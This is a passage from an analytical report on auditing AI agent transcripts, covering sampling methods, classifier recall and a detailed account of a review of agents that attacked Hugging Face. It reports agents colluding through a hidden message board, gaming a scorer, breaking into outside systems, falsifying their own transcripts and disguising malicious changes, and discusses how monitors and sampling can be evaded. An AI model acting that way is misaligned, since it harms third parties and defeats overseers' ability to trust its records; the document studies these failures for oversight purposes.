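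In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated the effect of ignoring such grouping. They compared eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. When they treated the tasks as independent, 18.8 percent of trials showed a difference that didn't exist. Grouping the tasks by project reduced this to 3.5 percent.

Scattered calls are hard to interpret, which is a serious drawback. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) classifies 4,636 cases from six existing safety tests for agents by what an observer would need to see to notice the risk. In 85 percent, a single output or action was enough. Another 13 percent required seeing a pattern over several steps, and 2 percent required working out the state of the whole job, such as which rules applied at that point. These percentages reflect what the designers of those tests chose to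 include. In one of the tests, the risk was visible in a single step in all 1,054 cases. Real runs may well contain more risks that a single step doesn't reveal.

If a reader recognises an isolated bad call half the time, the 86 percent falls to about 62 percent. Even that figure assumes that the reader's misses are independent. Suppose a-093 had made 40 deletions on the same instruction from a-018. A reader who didn't know about the finance department's condition would find nothing wrong with any of them. If the reader is equally likely to recognise all the bad calls or none, the figure is 43 percent. That is still more than three times the 13 percent for whole transcripts, but the chance of recognition may be close to zero when a condition was lost two levels up.

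The reviewer could instead sample single calls and read some context around each, such as the message that started the agent and the calls just before. At five minutes per call, two and a half hours would cover 30 calls instead of 300. For rare faults, the chance of finding one is roughly proportional to the number of calls read multiplied by the chance of recognising a bad one. Spending ten times as long on each call is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the reviewer at least ten times as likely to recognise a fault. Reading context can do that for a breach of permission that is invisible in the call itself, but not for a fault that readers already recognise half the time, such as a password typed into a command.

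### Reading the risky actions and sampling the rest

A reviewer can give a folder deletion a higher chance of selection than a file search. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they are not prepared to accept sampling risk, and to sample from the rest.

In the example run, software could list about 20 irreversible commands. Suppose it also lists 100 actions that reached outside the company, such as emails and uploads. The reviewer reads all 120 and draws another 180 at random from the remaining 6,120 calls. If q is the probability that a single bad call is on the list, the chance of reading it is

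q + (1 − q) × 180/6,120.

With q = 0.8 this comes to 81 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for 300 random calls. If the list is useless (q = 0), the chance drops to 2.9 percent. Since the list makes up only 2 percent of the calls, it doesn't have to be very good to do better than a random selection. Most of the extra time goes to reading context. At five minutes each, the 120 listed actions take ten hours.

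Researchers already select traces in similar ways. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes using traces to insure the risks of agents, describes an expert review of 300 coding sessions. The sample included all 117 sessions that a rule had rated high-risk, all 12 rated low-risk, and 171 rated medium-risk, with preference given to sessions with features such as actions that changed the state of a system. The review agreed with the rule's rating in 92.7 percent of cases, though the paper cautions that this figure doesn't carry over to other settings. *OpenClawBench* samples separately from each category of event, so that the human check isn't limited to frequent and easy cases.

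A reviewer who selects actions this way needs to estimate the bad calls in each group separately. Suppose the reviewer finds three bad calls among the 120 listed actions and one among the 180 random ones. The reviewer read the listed group completely, so its count is three. The random actions come from the other 6,120, so the one bad call found there represents 6,120/180 = 34. The estimate for the whole run is therefore 3 + 34 = 37. Applying the combined rate of four in 300 to the whole run would give 83, a worse estimate because it also scales up the three listed calls. The estimate of 37 is still very rough, because one bad call among 180 is compatible with anything from one to about 187 in that part of the run.

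The list can only include calls of a kind somebody thought of as risky. It would include a-093's deletion, but it would miss a call that copied customers' phone numbers into the wrong column of the new database, because that would look like ordinary work. The 180 random calls test whether the list is missing calls like that. Even if all 180 are clean, there could still be up to about 100 bad calls outside the list, so a clean sample gives little assurance about rare acts. The sample is much more useful when it turns up a bad call.

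In that case, IAASA suggests looking for a feature the errors share and checking every item that has it. A reviewer who finds one wrong column could have software find every call that wrote to the customer table, and add such calls to the list for future runs. Under the standard, an auditor may dismiss an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", after further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't represent the rest.

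*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recommends a similar mix of random and risk-based selection for audits in which staff at AI companies are questioned about work that AI did for them. By the formula used for tool calls, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of uncovering a problem that affects a quarter of the work, but a problem that affects 5 percent requires 90 audits for the same chance. For these rarer failures, the proposal relies more on warning signs. Auditors may drop a case they picked for its apparent risk if a closer look reassures them, but they must complete every randomly drawn case. Reviewers of traces need the same rule, because skipping random calls that look boring would reintroduce the judgement that the random sample is meant to test.

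### Estimating what a classifier missed

A classifier sweep also divides the trace into calls that somebody will read and calls that probably nobody will. Checking the flags shows how many are correct. To estimate recall, the reviewer also has to sample the calls that the classifier didn't flag:

recall ≈ T/(T + Uf/m),

where T is the number of correct flags, U is the number of unflagged calls, m is how many of those the reviewer reads, and f is how many of the m turn out to be bad.

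Suppose a sweep looks for agents that opened files outside their assigned folder. It flags 320 calls, and the reviewer confirms 240 of them. The reviewer then reads 300 of the 5,920 unflagged calls and finds eight more cases. That suggests about 158 misses in total and a recall of 240/398, or 60 percent. The 95 percent interval is wide, running from roughly 44 to 78 percent, but even at the upper end the sweep misses about 22 percent of cases.

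This method gives unreliable estimates of recall when harms are rare. In the earlier example of a sweep, the run contained ten harmful calls and the classifier caught nine, so its true recall was 90 percent. A sample of 300 unflagged calls would miss the tenth about 95 percent of the time, and the estimated recall would then be 100 percent. By the rule of three, the classifier could still have missed up to about 59 harmful calls, so recall might be as low as 13 percent. If the sample included the tenth call, the formula would project about 20 misses and a recall of 31 percent. Planted errors are a better way to test how well a tool finds rare acts.

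Ameur and colleagues propose a more general scheme for checking a model's verdicts on whole runs. The model judges every run, and software then draws some runs at random for a human to judge as well. The draw may favour certain runs, but every run must have a known chance of selection that is greater than zero, whatever the model's verdict. The estimated success rate over n runs is

(1/n) Σ [m + (R/φ)(Y − m)].

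Here m is the predicted chance that a run succeeded, based on the model's verdict and features such as the run's length. Y is the human's verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure), φ is the chance that a human would check the run, and R is 1 if a human did and 0 otherwise. Suppose a run had a one in ten chance of being checked, the prediction was 0.9, and the human finds that the run failed. The correction of −0.9 is then multiplied by ten, because it also represents similar runs that nobody checked. If the selection chances and human verdicts are correct, the estimate has no systematic error, even if the predictions are poor.

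The usual shortcut is to measure the model's error rates once and apply them to every agent. In a test on partly simulated data for four agents, this misjudged success rates by up to 0.245 and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random human checks, the systematic error stayed below 0.003.

The shortcut fails because a model's error rates depend on what it is reading. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three model judges that assessed web agents, though they did not repeat it. The judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest. Length may not be the only cause, but a reviewer who measures an analysis agent's accuracy on short traces shouldn't assume it will be as accurate on an overnight run.

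Giving every run the same chance of a human check may be good enough. In theory, people should check runs more often when the prediction is less certain. But in a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, equal chances increased the variance of the estimate by less than 8 percent compared with the best possible allocation. The advantage of targeting could be larger for rare harms, which they did not study.

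Stopping as soon as the results look convincing is riskier. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95 percent intervals after every run, the intervals stayed correct throughout in only 53.5 percent of 200 simulated audits. Their wider intervals, which remain valid however often someone checks the results, stayed correct in 99.5 percent. That validity is guaranteed only if the agent doesn't change and its tasks are independent, so the wider intervals suit an audit of many separate runs better than an audit of calls from the same run. A reviewer can also avoid the problem by choosing the sample size before starting.

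### Unpredictable selection and deterrence

A selection rule that is systematic but not random may fail in ways that are easy to overlook. IAASA allows auditors to take, for example, every 50th item from a random starting point, but only if the interval doesn't match a pattern in the data. In the example run, every agent makes 40 calls. A reviewer who sorts the trace by agent and takes every 20th call will see the same two positions in all 156 transcripts. If those are the 20th and 40th calls, the sample won't show how agents begin.

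Asking a model to choose at random is also unreliable. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to send about 1 percent of customer requests to human review at random. In one test, GPT-6 Sol chose 17 of 1,008 requests, and all 17 were among the 18 whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1 percent of the possible range. Anyone who knew this pattern and could choose their request's identifier could have avoided review. The other models hardly chose any requests. All four did well when each request came with a random number, so ordinary software should make the draw, preferably after the run has ended.

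If nobody can predict which calls a reviewer will read, the audit may also discourage bad behaviour that it doesn't find. Someone who stands to gain G from a shortcut, and to lose L if a reviewer catches it, has reason to avoid it when

a × r × L > G,

where a is the chance that a reviewer reads the call and r is the chance of recognising what is wrong with it. With 300 random calls from the example run and r = 0.5, the loss would have to be about 42 times the gain. If reviewers read every action of that type, twice the gain would be enough. Random sampling alone is therefore a weak deterrent against a single act, unless the penalty is severe.

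The calculation also applies only to someone who can lose something, and a subagent that has finished its work can't. Its successors might behave differently if the developer trained them on audit results, or if they had learned to be more careful when they expect an inspection. But a model that is careful only when it expects an inspection is hardly reassuring, so it is even more important that agents can't tell which actions people will read.

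The people who direct the agents are a more obvious target for audit pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes telling staff about an audit only after the auditors have prepared for it, so that staff have too little time to catch up on work they never understood. A failed audit would pause any release that depends on the work, and after repeated failures the whole unit could lose its permission to release anything, though failures aren't supposed to hurt individual performance reviews. The proposal cites experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. An audit of traces could put similar pressure on whoever started a run and accepted its result.

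But that person usually can't change the model. If the model itself tends to delete things without asking, the developer has to fix it, and one customer's audit gives the developer little reason to. A customer who reads 300 calls from a single run will usually miss a fault that occurs once per run. If 60 customers each did the same, the chance that at least one of them found it would be 95 percent, the same as for the 60 nightly runs. The developer would feel some pressure only if customers who found the fault reported it to the developer or to somebody who collects such reports.

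## Reviewing 1,300 agent transcripts after the Hugging Face attack

After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside investigators used most of these methods in a single review. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to safely use AI models that may not be trustworthy. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe what the agents did and are unusually frank about what went wrong in their own review.

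### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a software repository they all used. They soon found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject such answers, so they set out to fool it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked, and got deep into its systems before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

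OpenAI had records of all this but didn't learn of the breach until about a week later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face noticed first and disclosed the attack on July 16. According to Lawfare, it suspected that a leading AI laboratory was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on July 20 and publicly took responsibility on July 21. It has since conceded that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

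There are three detailed accounts of the attack. Hugging Face published a technical one on July 29, with code and other evidence from its own systems. OpenAI's 37-page account, published on August 26, is almost entirely prose and, as Forlini points out, leaves out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents. The outside investigators' account, published the same day, focuses on how the agents behaved and relies on timelines from the two companies for some details of what happened on Hugging Face's servers.

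The accounts confirm each other in places. For example, the transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on July 13. OpenAI's account is less useful as a check on the investigators' findings because it draws partly on their work. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's account before publication or test its claims.

### Sixty-eight years of reading

The investigators worked from two sets of records: the agents' transcripts, and a copy of the part of the repository that the agents had used as a message board. OpenAI kept some figures on the size of the transcripts out of the published report, but most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was 2 million tokens (an assumption, and possibly a low one), each transcript held about 1.5 million words. At 238 words a minute, reading all 1,300 would take

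1,300 × 1,500,000 / 238 ≈ 8.2 million minutes,

or about 137,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 68 years. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. If all three had done nothing but read for 12 hours on each of those days, they would have finished about two transcripts.

The message board was smaller. Most of its 1.2 million entries were fragments of some 6,000 files, and the rest included about 63,000 messages. At 30 seconds each, a person could read the messages in 525 hours, or 13 working weeks. But many made little sense on their own. The first one was

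`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The agent that wrote it was looking for ideas because no other part of the target program used the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit. A reader would be unlikely to guess this without the agent's transcript.

The investigators first thought that PHASEONE meant a phase of some project, and didn't learn until their third visit that it was a name. The agent that founded the board used it, as did a later agent that took over the founder's research and became one of the board's main coordinators. While it was active, the later agent sent about a tenth of the board's work assignments. In *Digital pantograph*, Sloan quotes an investigator who admits that they were missing key parts of the story until almost the end.

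The investigators had analysis agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, often with large trees of subagents. The agents used roughly $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided for free. By the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. At that speed, models could in theory read the assumed 2.6 billion tokens in six and a half minutes.

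Reading speed was therefore no longer the main obstacle. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, a person would need at least 35 hours to read them, plus time to check them against the transcripts. The review had itself become a large multi-agent run, in which subagents read the evidence and the investigators mostly saw reports.

### How random messages exposed a gap

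During the first visit, from the evening of July 29 to July 31, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. It had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face.

That is a sensible way to find agents that took part in a break-in, but it can't show how many others the search missed. On August 3 the investigators proposed a much broader collection of data, but also offered to go ahead with what they had if they could state its limits. OpenAI chose the second option because it was faster, and invited them back to clear up their questions about the existing data.

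During this second visit, on August 5 and 6, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent search the 285 or so transcripts for the writer of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six of the 15. It then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack:

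| Test of the first 285 transcripts | Attack messages traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4–48% |
| OpenAI's search of the same messages | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| OpenAI's larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20–30% |

(The intervals are calculated from the published counts.)

Taken at face value, the interval in the first row rules out the possibility that the transcripts contained half of the relevant activity. The second row covers the same messages but doesn't rule this out, because the first search missed half of the matches and its interval doesn't account for missed matches. The larger sample settled the question. After allowing for some missed matches, OpenAI estimated the share at roughly 30 percent.

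On August 12 OpenAI invited the investigators back to study a more complete set of transcripts. Without the random sample, they would probably have published an account based on less than a third of the relevant activity, and nobody could have known how much was missing.

The investigators received a new set of 1,196 transcripts for their third visit, on August 15 and 16. OpenAI had selected them with a simple text search for the board's location, limited to ExploitGym agents running between July 7 and 13. With the earlier transcripts, this made about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 random messages and repeated the test. This time, for 93 of them, the analysis agent found the exact action that had written the message. For six more, it probably found the right agent, or an agent whose script had sent the message. It could not trace the last one.

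The published breakdown of these results adds up to 101 because it lists seven messages in the middle group instead of six. One of the seven may be counted twice. An automatic script sent one of the messages dated after the writer's transcript ended, and the breakdown has a separate row for a message sent by a script. Either way, one message has no known source.

One miss in 100 gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 4.7 percent of such messages came from agents outside the set. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their agents wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. That is probably right, but the sample alone supports a lower bound only slightly above 95 percent. They estimate that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the board. The 93 exact matches are compatible with anything from 86 to 97 percent.

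Activity was missing because some transcripts ended too early and agents' working environments sometimes reset, which wiped the latest part of the record. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that had lost its record of writing them, then noticed the unfamiliar messages under its name and reasoned about them.

A more serious limitation is that the test and the search for transcripts both started from the board, so both could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using it. By subtraction, the second search missed roughly 100 of the first 285 transcripts, so it evidently did not find everything OpenAI had linked to the intrusion. Agents also communicated in other places, though OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages they exchanged through the repository. This is consistent with the investigators' understanding, but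 they did not check it carefully.

### Putting the events in order

The fuller set also let the investigators work out how the agents had influenced each other. OpenAI had started the agents separately, so there was no top-level agent and there were no parent-subagent links, and a reviewer had to reconstruct the connections from messages. In July, one person quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) had assumed there was a hierarchy, asking whether "the top-level agent" had known about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its aims.

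GPT-5.6 Sol did this by going through the transcripts piece by piece. In each piece it picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and acted on. Software then matched the writers with the readers. The resulting database of about 110,000 messages contained duplicates and probably many messages that agents had tried and failed to post. But it also included some context for each message, which the board alone did not provide.

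For example, the investigators could identify the agent that took the decisive step of finding login details for Hugging Face, but not, for certain, the agent that gave it the job. On July 9 the board's founder asked whether anyone had such details. The next morning, an agent called 38148c found two working sets and shared them. The investigators think a third agent, MARB051, had assigned the task, because 38148c reasoned that it had to report to "MARB". They could not check this against the transcript because they added this part after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they no longer had access.

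To put events in order, they also had to estimate when each action happened. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told them that recovering the action times would take too long. They started from the points where an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the computer's clock, and spaced the steps between those points evenly. If an agent saw that it was 10:00 and, 40 steps later, that it was 10:20, they put the tenth step at 10:05.

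They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These tests were weighted towards stretches with many known times, so they are weak evidence of accuracy at the beginnings and ends of transcripts. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The order of the main events over several days is therefore fairly reliable, but claims about which of two agents had an idea first are less reliable if the events were only minutes apart.

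### Twelve sweeps

The investigators ran twelve classifier sweeps over all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts to find particular kinds of behaviour. For each piece of a transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the most relevant entries, explained what happened in them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions with the most notable examples. It sometimes had a subagent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.

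| What the sweep looked for | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the attack | About 700 agents |
| Communicating outside the main board | Several other places |
| Deleting or changing messages | Attempts, but no success seen |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No other major target seen except OpenAI itself; investigators read the analysis quickly |
| Large joint projects | Investigators read little of the analysis |
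| Team structures | Investigators read little of the analysis |
| Helping other agents without clear benefit | Many examples |
| Deceiving humans | Some examples, such as harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious changes |
| Evading security checks | Investigators read little of the analysis; published examples come from an earlier sweep |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts, with successes in at least 96 transcripts |
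| Manipulating their own written reasoning | No evidence |
| Alerting humans | Three to six agents considered it; none did |

In four of the twelve sweeps, one model searched all the transcripts and another summarised what it found, but the investigators had little or no time to review the results.

Sweeps could also miss behaviour they were meant to find. The sweep for communication outside the main board missed a method that the sweep for deleted messages then found. Results also depended heavily on how the behaviour was defined. By a narrow definition, at least 20 percent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50 percent.

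Missed behaviour matters most where a sweep found little or nothing. The investigators report that no agent alerted a human, but they can't be certain, because a sweep that missed other behaviour could also have missed an agent that tried to. Their finding that very few agents even considered it is safer, because it would take a great many misses to overturn.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

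Some of the errors were ordinary mistakes with large consequences. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not realise this for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched all the transcripts for anything interesting and made many claims that proved unfounded when checked, although it also found some useful examples of conflict between agents.

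Other errors were matters of judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

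A second opinion from the same model was therefore worse than none, because it excused the act on grounds that no human reviewer would have accepted. A program that checked the first write-up's citations would probably not have caught the problem either.

Another reason for caution was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to assess the agents' actions, had itself taken part in the attack. About 5 percent of the attacking agents used it, and nearly all the rest used an unreleased OpenAI model. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but said it might have done so without their noticing.

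OpenAI could have checked one or two of the sweeps by repeating them with another company's model. It probably would not have wanted to send its models' unpublished reasoning to a competitor, but it could have avoided that by running an openly available model on its own computers. Such a model might have been weaker, but it would not have been judging copies of itself.

The investigators read many board messages themselves, along with selected passages from many transcripts and a few passages chosen at random. Analysis agents had supplied most of the selected passages, so these spot checks were unlikely to reveal what the agents had left out. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they also say a similar review without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

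### Records that did not match what happened

Some of the agents in this incident had altered the log, which the studies of self-reports treated as the reliable record. They wanted to fool a scorer they imagined, and they made some entries in their own transcripts show commands or results that differed from what had happened.

The investigators' first sweep for deception missed this tampering. They noticed it only later, while following up on results from this kind of sweep, and then designed a sweep specifically for tampering. After further analysis, they found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. The true number is probably higher, because the new sweep also missed a known case in the transcript of the board's founder.

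All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise once someone looked at them. This is only partly reassuring, because more skilful falsifications would be harder to find. The investigators argue that they should have seen cases of intermediate skill if agents had progressed to that level. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same sweeps that had missed the obvious cases.

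The agents' reasoning helped the investigators a great deal because the agents discussed the falsifications openly in it. A separate sweep found no sign that they were manipulating their reasoning. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim in altering transcripts was always to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Agents that wanted to deceive human investigators might not have written their plans so openly.

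The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, mainly because the agents had little reason to, but they can't exclude it. Agents tried to delete or change messages, and the investigators saw no attempt succeed. But they had no transcripts from the last days before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, which probably made deletion fairly easy.

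### What the review established

Simple counts on nearly complete records give the firmest results. Over a thousand agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, although they were supposed to be isolated. Text searches and the tracing of random messages both support this finding, which doesn't depend much on an analysis agent's judgement. The same is true of the broad sequence of events, from the founding of the board on July 8 to the height of the attack on July 11.

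The figure of 700 attackers is less exact because it comes from a single sweep. It counts any agent that did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for login details, so some of the 700 may have done very little. But the finding that most agents on the board joined in doesn't depend on that figure. Of the 533 agents present when the attack took off, more than 90 percent took part, at least briefly.

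According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, not to steal answers. This claim deserves more caution than it has usually received. Part of the evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis agents found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' records. When one analysis agent had to choose a main motive for each of the 100, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They also note that the two motives were hard to separate, since an agent could want other agents' records to learn about the scorer.

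The idea that impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat has better support. The investigators saw this in the agents' reasoning, and according to Forlini, OpenAI's own analysis found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22 percent.

The investigators also concluded that the agents knew they were doing something unintended. To reach this conclusion, they ran classifiers over only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, mostly from the first 285. The quotations they give are explicit. In one, an agent reasoned that the user had authorised work on the target server but not on Hugging Face's systems. The evidence leaves little doubt that many agents knew, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how many.

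The review left some basic questions unanswered. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but they did not examine the ends of those transcripts to confirm it. They also don't know what agents did with the administrator rights to the repository after obtaining them on July 13.

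With another week, the reviewers could probably have settled several of these points. They couldn't look anything up while writing much of the report because they were away from OpenAI's offices. In one place, they quote an agent's reasoning and admit they have lost track of which agent it was.

### OpenAI's control over the review

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine and what they could publish. It set the review period as June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about topics such as the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning and attempts at concealment.

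Shortly before, METR had called for wider-ranging investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to find out which motives lay behind an AI model's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' reasoning, but not how training had shaped it, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how OpenAI conducted its own investigation.

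The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. They also could not run experiments on the unreleased model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI told them the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and they saw no sign that this was untrue.

OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the investigators' published report. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some numbers, and some of the remaining figures may be rounded in ways the investigators have agreed not to describe. The investigators negotiated the wording around many of the cuts. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts marked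 in the text.

Critics objected that a review on these terms shouldn't be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the period, supplied the data and edited the result, and it could decline to invite the same people after the next incident. Some also thought three people and six days were far too little for an event of this size.

The investigators took no payment apart from the free credits, and they described most of these restrictions themselves. They considered OpenAI very forthcoming and thought the report was much stronger because OpenAI let them return twice with better data. The record supports them. Their random sample showed that the first transcripts were badly incomplete, and OpenAI confirmed this with a larger sample and then supplied the rest. A company that mainly wanted to hide the extent of the attack would have had little reason to do that. But the sample could not reveal anything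 that OpenAI had left outside the agreed period or that had never appeared on the board.

Critics also argued that the investigators should have insisted on seeing how the cooperation began, or withdrawn if OpenAI refused. The investigators had requested and received one transcript from June 26, which shows an agent discovering a message board that others were already using. OpenAI wiped that board on July 6, before the agents in the main set of transcripts began their work. The investigators replied that root causes were outside the agreed scope, as their report says. That is a fair defence of the report, but it does not explain how the cooperation began. OpenAI assured the investigators that nothing critical had happened between June 26 and July 6, but they could not check this.

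METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these incentives influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they say they stand by their substantive conclusions.

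## When a stored log counts as accountability

OpenAI's records of the attack on Hugging Face were good enough to reconstruct most of the events, but they were no use until somebody read them. People disagree about whether a company that merely keeps such records can call its agents accountable, partly because they disagree about what "accountable" means.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complains that the word "accountability" has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or organisation, and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

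By this definition a log isn't accountability, however complete it is. Bovens makes the same point about transparency, which can give a forum information but doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will look at it. He also requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman usually can't force an agency to change, but parliament can put pressure on the minister in charge.

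Bovens was writing about public bodies in the EU. Applied to a run by AI agents, his definition leads to five questions:

1. Who reads the log, and are they independent of the people whose conduct is in question?
2. When do they read it?
3. Can they see the whole trace, or only what the company under review has picked out?
4. Could they realistically find the wrong action in it?
5. What can happen to the person or company responsible?

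In the invented database move, the engineer who started the run might find that the archives were deleted and quietly restore them from a backup. The review would then have worked, but nobody would have accounted for the deletion. There would be accountability if the finance department could demand the trace, ask how its condition got lost and take the matter to the chief executive, even weeks later. The delay is not an objection in itself, since *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement of the idea, says accountability "basically takes place ex post".

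A forum also has to decide whom to hold to account. In a large organisation, so many people contribute to a result that outsiders often can't tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation itself, its head, any member for the conduct of the whole, or each person for their own part. He considers the last option, individual accountability, the fairest.

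Holding an individual accountable also requires the most complete trace. To decide whether an employee was to blame for the lost archives, a forum would have to follow every step from the deletion back to the original request, in which the employee told the agents to keep the archives. To hold the company responsible, it would only need to show that the company's agents deleted them. So even if a log is too long for reviewers to work out how a mistake happened, it can still show whose agents made it.

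### Logs that nobody opens

Bovens mentions talk of an "audit explosion", a phrase that comes from the accounting scholar Michael Power. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power argues that auditors often can't inspect an organisation's work directly, so they inspect its systems for controlling the work. Organisations respond by producing whatever records are easiest to audit, and the audit then reassures people whether or not the work is good.

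This could also happen with agents. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a company logs every tool call, restricts access to the logs and keeps them for six months. The company would pass the audit without anyone opening a transcript, including the one that records the deletion of the archives.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a related case in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. People can see inside a system without understanding it. Disclosure also achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act. An organisation can also conceal something by releasing so much material that nobody finds it. The trace of the example run would make things just as hard to find, even if the company had nothing to hide.

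Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. He finds little evidence that people can do the oversight these policies require. The policies can therefore do harm by making a faulty tool look safe and shifting the blame to the staff who operate it. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. By that standard, a company that cites log review in defense of its agents would have to measure how many planted errors its reviewers find. People missed many defects in the experiments on much shorter material, so many companies might not want to take that measurement.

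None of the three works is about AI agents, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines what 63 public documents about agents describe. Forty-six were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| Function | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
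| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

(Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document.)

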